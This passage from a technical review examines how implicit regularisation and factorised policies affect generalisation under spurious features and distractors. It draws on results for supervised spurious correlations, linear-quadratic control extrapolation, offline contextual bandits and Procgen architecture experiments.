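If the spurious feature is relatively ten times less noisy, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 towards a label of 1. Yang and colleagues argue that the network keeps this dependence until the end of training. The spurious feature already gives nearly zero loss on most examples, and the network can memorise the few exceptions. This last step is an argument rather than part of the theorem, but their results with standard training fit it:

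| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the distractor) | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| UrbanCars (two distractors) | 97.6% | 28.4% |

They also used the early dependence to find the exceptions. Clustering the network's outputs within the first two passes through these datasets separated many of them from the typical examples. Training with more weight on the smaller clusters raised worst-group accuracy to 91.6%, 90.3% and 76.9% respectively.

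The two studies reach different outcomes because their data constrain the model differently. Jain and colleagues' classifier keeps receiving new exceptions, which it can't memorise, and one linear rule fits them all. In the distractor problem there are no exceptions once a policy fits every training environment, so nothing removes its remaining dependence on the nuisance input. This dependence can partly fade if one environment supplies far more data than another. With κ = 3, a policy trained from zero first fits the common environment, taking 10% of its action from the signal. This share rises to 18% as the policy learns the rare environment, then stays there.

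Rich training may also make a network depend on the distractor sooner. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared ordinary training with nearly lazy training of the same networks. To make training lazy, they multiplied every change in the network's output by 100 and reduced the learning rate to match. On CelebA and Waterbirds, ordinary training was quicker to learn the examples where the distractor and the label agreed. When both networks did equally well on those examples, the lazy one did better on the examples where they disagreed. The difference largely disappeared later in training, and ordinary training finished slightly ahead on Waterbirds.

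They explain the pattern with a linear model whose weights are squares of the trained parameters, with one parameter for each principal direction of the inputs. In rich training, which starts from small weights, this model learns each direction at a speed proportional to its correlation with the labels. In lazy training, the speed depends on the size of the inputs but not on the labels. Suppose one direction has an input of 2 and a target of ½, and a second has an input of 1 and a target of 4. Lazy training learns the first direction four times as fast as the second, whereas rich training learns the second four times as fast as the first, apart from logarithmic factors.

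In the scaled scalar example, however, only one principal direction has a non-zero target. It combines the signal with all the training distractors in the ratio m to κ, so learning the directions in a different order can't separate the signal from the distractors.

### When the preference helps

When the data separate the signal from the distractor, a preference for strong components can help under distribution shift. One example is the pooled version of Xu and colleagues' matrix-sensing problem, with a shared part of strength 1, an average spurious part of strength 0.3, and both starting at 0.0001. When a balanced two-layer product has learned 99% of the shared part, it has learned only 2% of the spurious part. When a single matrix has learned 99% of the shared part, it has also learned 99% of the spurious part. Stopping training at that point therefore leaves the factorised model almost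 free of the spurious part. If the strengths were swapped, the factorised model would have learned almost nothing except the spurious part.

This low-rank advantage disappears if training continues, but a preference for small-norm policies can help even when the policy fits the training data exactly. For example, if a distractor is a third as large as the signal, the minimum-norm policy takes 90% of its action from the signal after training in a single environment.

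Learning the strongest pattern first also helps with label noise. George and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Compared with lazy training, ordinary training spent longer learning the correctly labelled images before it began to memorise the others, and it reached a lower test error. The random labels had no consistent pattern, so the strongest pattern in the data was the right one. A distractor such as Sonic's timer does have a consistent pattern within each training environment, so it is much harder to filter out this way.

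## Does the effect extend to other shifts and to deep policies?

In the distractor problem, a new environment changes only what the agent observes, but an agent may also have to start from states it never started from in training. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study this shift in a version of LQR where the agent sees the true state. They find that gradient descent can learn useful actions for unseen starting states, even though the minimum-norm policy would do nothing there. Their linear policy is a single matrix, so the result concerns implicit regularisation in general and does not show what factorising would add.

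### Starting from unseen states

After an action a = Ks, the state becomes As + Ba. Training uses a few starting states, which don't span all n dimensions. The cost is the sum of ‖s‖² over the starting state and the next H steps. In the main analysis, B is an orthogonal matrix and the cost doesn't penalise actions, so the best policy sends every state to zero in one step, with a = −B⁻¹As. A policy reaches the lowest training cost if and only if it does this for every training start, and its response in directions orthogonal to those starts doesn't affect the training cost. If the cost also penalised actions, the best policy would usually bring the state to zero gradually, and the states along the way could determine its response in further directions.

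To measure extrapolation, Razin and colleagues start the system at a unit vector in each direction perpendicular to the training starts and average the squared length of the state one step later. They divide this by the same average for a policy that acts correctly at the training starts and takes no action in the perpendicular directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation. A second measure is the same ratio computed with the excess cost over all H steps. The comparison policy is also the minimum-norm solution, so the ratio would be 1 if gradient descent found that solution, as it does in ordinary regression.

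Gradient descent from K = 0 can do better because the early policy is too weak to send the state to zero. The state may then move in new directions, and the gradient adjusts the policy's response in those directions too. Once the policy fits the training start states exactly, the state no longer reaches those directions, but the changes to the weights remain. In the distractor problem, the gradients contain only the directions that an exact fit already determines, so gradient descent provides no extra benefit.

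Razin and colleagues prove that the policy K gives zero action in every direction perpendicular to all the states that occur during training. For example, if A and B are both the identity, the state stays in the span of the training starts throughout training, and the ratio stays at 1. From an unseen start of length 1 perpendicular to the training starts, the state then doesn't move, which adds 1 to the cost at each of the H steps.

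At the other extreme, they choose an A that moves the first component of the state into the second, the second into the third, and so on, with the last returning to the first. Training uses a single start, with a 1 in the first component and zeros elsewhere. Without control, this state passes through every component in turn. If H is a multiple of n and the step size is 1/(H²/n + H), gradient descent reaches an exact fit in one step. Working out that step shows that the policy's response to component d is a fraction

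1 − 2(d − 1)/(H + n)

of the correct response. Later components get smaller fractions because the state first reaches them later, when fewer steps remain in which a better action could reduce the cost. As H grows, every fraction approaches 1, so extrapolation becomes perfect in the limit. With n = 5, the ratio is 0.30 for H = 5 and 0.048 for H = 20. The sum of squared weights for H = 5 is 2.2, compared with 1 for the minimum-norm policy. A single matrix that starts from zero therefore doesn't always reach the minimum-norm solution in control.

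### Step size and factorising

The perfect result depends on taking one large step. To see this, suppose that the state has two components, which A swaps, and that B is the identity. Training starts in component 1. Let k₁ and k₂ be the fractions of the correct response in the two components. For H = 2 the cost is

1 + (1 − k₁)² + (1 − k₁)²(1 − k₂)².

The cost is lowest when k₁ = 1, whatever the value of k₂. As k₁ approaches 1, the slope of the cost with respect to k₂ vanishes, so k₂ stops wherever it is. One large step takes k₂ to 0.5, while very small steps take it only to 0.25.

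The same equations also show what factorising would do. With two balanced layers, each response changes at a rate proportional to its own size. The gradient initially pushes k₁ twice as hard as k₂, so k₁ pulls ahead. If both start at 0.0001, k₂ has reached only about 0.006 when k₁ reaches 1. The table gives the share of the correct action that each policy takes from the unseen start:

| Policy and training | H = 2 | Limit of long horizons |
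|---|---|---|
| Single matrix, one large step | 50% | 100% |
| Single matrix, small steps | 25% | 36% |
| Two balanced layers, small steps | 0.6% | 24% |

Factorising makes extrapolation worse here because it favours the response that lowers the training cost fastest, which leaves the other response less time to develop before training ends. This calculation assumes that the small layers are already aligned with the two components. Layers with a large imbalance would behave more like the single matrix.

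### Random and nonlinear systems

Most systems lie between the two extremes. Razin and colleagues study systems where the entries of A are independent normal numbers with variance 1/n. Such a system almost surely carries any non-zero starting state into all n dimensions if it runs for long enough. They prove that a single small gradient step improves extrapolation: the expected one-step measure, divided by its expectation for the comparison policy, is at most

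1 − ηH(H − 1)/n.

The theorem requires an extremely small step size η, so it guarantees only a tiny improvement, at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ when n = H = 5. Another version applies to individual systems with high probability, but for H = 2 and a probability of 90% it requires more than 12,600 state variables. These results show that extrapolation begins in the first step, but not that a fully trained policy extrapolates well.

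The experiments are more informative about trained policies. With five state variables and H = 5, Razin and colleagues found that policies did not extrapolate when A was the identity, but extrapolated substantially, though imperfectly, with the shifting and random systems. The policies often extrapolated less with random systems than with the shifting one, which the theory doesn't explain.

Razin and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to hold a simulated quadcopter at a target position. A new network produces actions close to zero, so both systems fall at first, and training includes states lower than the starting ones. The trained networks then worked almost perfectly from unseen starts below the training starts. To check whether good performance from the training starts guaranteed this result, the researchers trained other networks to do well from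 those starts and badly from the unseen ones. They succeeded, so ordinary training must have favoured policies that extrapolate. The experiments didn't compare networks with and without extra linear layers.

It is hard to say how many directions the training states span in larger problems. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, analyse very wide two-layer policies in the lazy regime. Under further assumptions, including deterministic dynamics, they prove that the states an agent reaches lie on a surface whose dimension is at most proportional to the number of action components, however many state variables there are. This doesn't necessarily limit extrapolation, because a curved surface can extend into many directions. For example, the one-dimensional curve (t, t², t³) spans three-dimensional space.

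Visiting more states doesn't solve the distractor problem. The observation in environment i is Oᵢs for every state s, so even perfect exploration of that environment covers only its n observation directions. The agent can learn about other distractor maps only in other environments.

### Sampled gradients

The LQR results above use exact gradients, but most reinforcement learning agents have to estimate them. In a common method, the agent adds random noise ε to its action, so that a = Ko + ε, and then changes K in proportion to εoᵀ multiplied by the reward that follows. The reward may be noisy, but every update is still a combination of observations from the training environments.

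The earlier conclusions about distractors therefore still hold under sampling if the optimiser is plain gradient descent. However, sampling errors affect K2, so they can change how strongly a factorised policy responds to unseen distractors. They also make training less likely to reach an exact fit.

### Learning from logged actions

Learning from a log of past decisions poses a different difficulty, because the log records the reward only for the action that was taken. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, study the one-step version, called a contextual bandit. In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a patient's records, and chooses one of a fixed set of actions. They find that overparameterised models work well when trained to predict rewards but badly when trained to learn the policy directly.

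Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2 in every context, and the log chose between them by tossing a coin. A simple policy-based method maximises the sum over the log of

(reward) × (policy's probability of the logged action)/(log's probability of that action).

Both rewards are positive, so in each context the sum is largest if the policy gives the logged action a probability of 1. A policy flexible enough to treat every context separately will copy the logged actions, which were chosen by coin toss, and so choose the worse action half the time. A less flexible policy has to make the same choice in many contexts, and the sum over those contexts is larger if it chooses the action with the higher reward.

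A value-based method instead predicts the reward of each action by least squares and chooses the action with the highest prediction. The prediction (1, 2) has zero error whichever action the log contains. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable if one prediction is optimal whichever action the log contains, as is the case here. The policy-based objective is action-stable only if exactly one action has a positive reward. Subtracting a number between the best and second-best rewards, such as 1.5 here, from every reward would achieve this. But the right number can differ between contexts, and finding it is generally as hard as predicting all the rewards.

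The value-based method still has to predict rewards for actions missing from the log, which it does by generalising from other contexts. This is an ordinary regression problem, so implicit regularisation can help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's average loss of reward, compared with the best policy, is at most

(2/√τ) × √(mean squared prediction error),

where τ is a lower bound on the probability with which the log chooses each action. For policy-based learning with two actions, they prove a lower bound on the loss in the training contexts. In the example the bound is ½, which is exactly what copying the coin tosses costs.

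That lower bound does not rule out better performance in new contexts, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues do so for nearest-neighbour policies, which copy the decision from the most similar training context. In some problems with noiseless rewards, the policy-based version falls short of the best policy by half the reward range even with unlimited data, whereas the value-based version finds the best policy. They conjecture that similar lower bounds hold for neural networks.

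Their experiments support this. With 100 training contexts and a network with 512 hidden units, they redrew the logged actions 20 times while keeping the contexts and rewards fixed. The policy-based networks changed considerably between draws, and the value-based networks changed much less. They then turned CIFAR-10 into a bandit problem in which each action is one of ten labels. Rewards of 1.1 for a correct label and 0.1 for an incorrect one make the policy-based objective unstable, while rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 make it stable. When the logged labels were chosen uniformly at random, training on only the logged actions reduced reward least for value-based learning and most for the unstable objective. This comparison used one run per method.

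These experiments tested the models on contexts from the training distribution and did not compare factorised models with single matrices. But they show a limit on what factorising could achieve. If all the highest-scoring policies copy random choices from the log, implicit regularisation can't correct those choices by selecting among these policies.

When actions affect later states, value-based learning usually relies on temporal-difference learning, which trains each predicted value to match the immediate reward plus the network's own prediction for the next state. *DR3* derives the implicit regulariser for this case and finds that it favours degenerate features, which fail to distinguish between situations. The paper proposes an explicit penalty to counteract this effect. The finding is consistent with the bandit results because a bandit has no next state, so its training targets are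 observed rewards.

### Do larger deep policies generalise better?

Larger networks often did better in Song and colleagues' Gym and CoinRun experiments, but other studies have had mixed results. Those studies all used nonlinear networks, so they don't isolate the effect of factorisation either.

*In Support of Over-Parametrization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* widened the policy and value networks on four Gym tasks and found some evidence that wider networks are better. It did not tune the training settings separately for each width, leaving that to future work. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that simply enlarging the networks did not improve performance, and it cites earlier work that attributes this to unstable training.

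Berg's *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance* varied network width and measured performance in unseen environments. Performance mostly improved with width or was already close to its best, except around certain widths, where results varied much more between runs and average performance dropped. Training performance also dropped around those widths, so the drop was at least partly a failure to learn the task. In one case, performance rose with width up to a point and then fell.

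Berg suggests a link to double descent, a pattern in supervised learning where test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data and falls again as the model grows further. This pattern doesn't explain the effect of widening a linear factorised policy because, beyond a certain width, extra hidden units don't let the policy fit the training environments any better.

Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in Frozen-Lake, a small grid game. They trained networks with one to three layers of 64 or 128 units and tracked the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its actions are. Entropy fell to nearly zero within 2,000 episodes in the smaller networks, but stayed high for much longer in the largest before falling. They interpret the late fall as implicit regularisation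 towards policies that generalise, but leave tests in unseen environments to future work. Low entropy means only that a policy chooses its actions consistently, so even a policy that relies entirely on a distractor can have zero entropy.

The effect of size may also depend on the task. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) varied the size of world models that predict how Atari games will develop. Larger models did worse in some games and better in others, and in a third group small models were already large enough. World models don't choose actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about policies.

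### Architecture and size in Procgen

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about unseen environments. The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with automatically generated levels. In the main experiments, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on the full range of levels. The base network, IMPALA, flattens its final image features into one long list and passes them to a linear layer. Trumpp and colleagues instead averaged each feature over all image positions before that layer, and they tested both designs at several widths.

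Their largest averaging network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than IMPALA, with 35% fewer weights. At double the standard width, IMPALA has 1,441,680 weights, 73% of them in the linear layer after flattening, while the averaging network has 409,488, with 4% in that layer. The two scored similarly on the training levels and differed mostly on unseen ones. The averaging network's actions also changed less when the experimenters shifted objects within the image. Its advantage was largest in games where the view isn't centred on the agent, so the position of objects in the image varies more.

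Averaging is linear, so if no nonlinear function comes between it and the next layer, the two form a product K2K1 in which K1 is fixed. This resembles a factorised policy, except that fixed averaging removes every policy that treats the same feature differently at different positions. The improvement is therefore evidence that restricting the network helps, not evidence for implicit regularisation. Trumpp and colleagues also changed the learning rate with width and trained with Adam, which has a different bias from plain gradient descent.

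Another way to restrict the policy is to learn which inputs to ignore. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) does this with a mask that removes unnecessary relations between parts of the state, and reports significantly better performance on unseen Procgen levels. The mask is an explicit part of the architecture, so this result doesn't test factorisation either.

### Visual distractors at test time

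Researchers studying control from images often train an agent in one clean environment and then test it with different colours or backgrounds. For a linear policy trained with a fixed background, a new background mostly changes the observation in directions that never occurred in training. The policy's response in those directions depends on its starting weights, as does its response to an unseen distractor.

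Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) derive bounds for this setting in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that the most important factor is how far the distraction moves the network's internal representation, and their experiments on simulated control tasks support this. In a factorised linear policy, that distance is ‖K1(o′ − o)‖, where o is the clean observation and o′ the distracted one, but the action changes by K2K1(o′ − o). Halving K1 and doubling K2 would halve the distance without changing any action, so a small distance guarantees a small change in the action only if K2 is not too large.

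Methods for this problem usually reduce the effect of distractions explicitly. *VIGOR* (2026), for example, trains agents in clean environments and tests them under unseen visual distractions on ten control and manipulation tasks. Its design comparisons cover data augmentation, which alters the training images, and additional training objectives, but not the width or depth of the policy.

### The missing test

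A simple way to test factorisation in a deep policy would be to replace the matrix in IMPALA's linear layer with a product of two matrices. At the standard width, this layer turns 2,048 image features into 256 outputs, so both versions could express the same policies if the product had at least 256 hidden units and no nonlinear function between its matrices. As in the controlled LQR experiment proposed earlier, both versions should start from the same end-to-end matrix and train equally well, here to the same reward, before being compared on unseen levels. Each version would also need its own tuned learning rate.

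The linear theory gives only limited guidance on what to expect. The image features change during training, so a direction that is absent at first may appear later, and no fixed set of weights in the first matrix stays frozen. Procgen agents also choose among 15 discrete actions using probabilities, so training doesn't require the outputs to match one exact linear target. No published study seems to have inserted purely linear layers into a deep policy and tested it in unseen environments, though one may exist.
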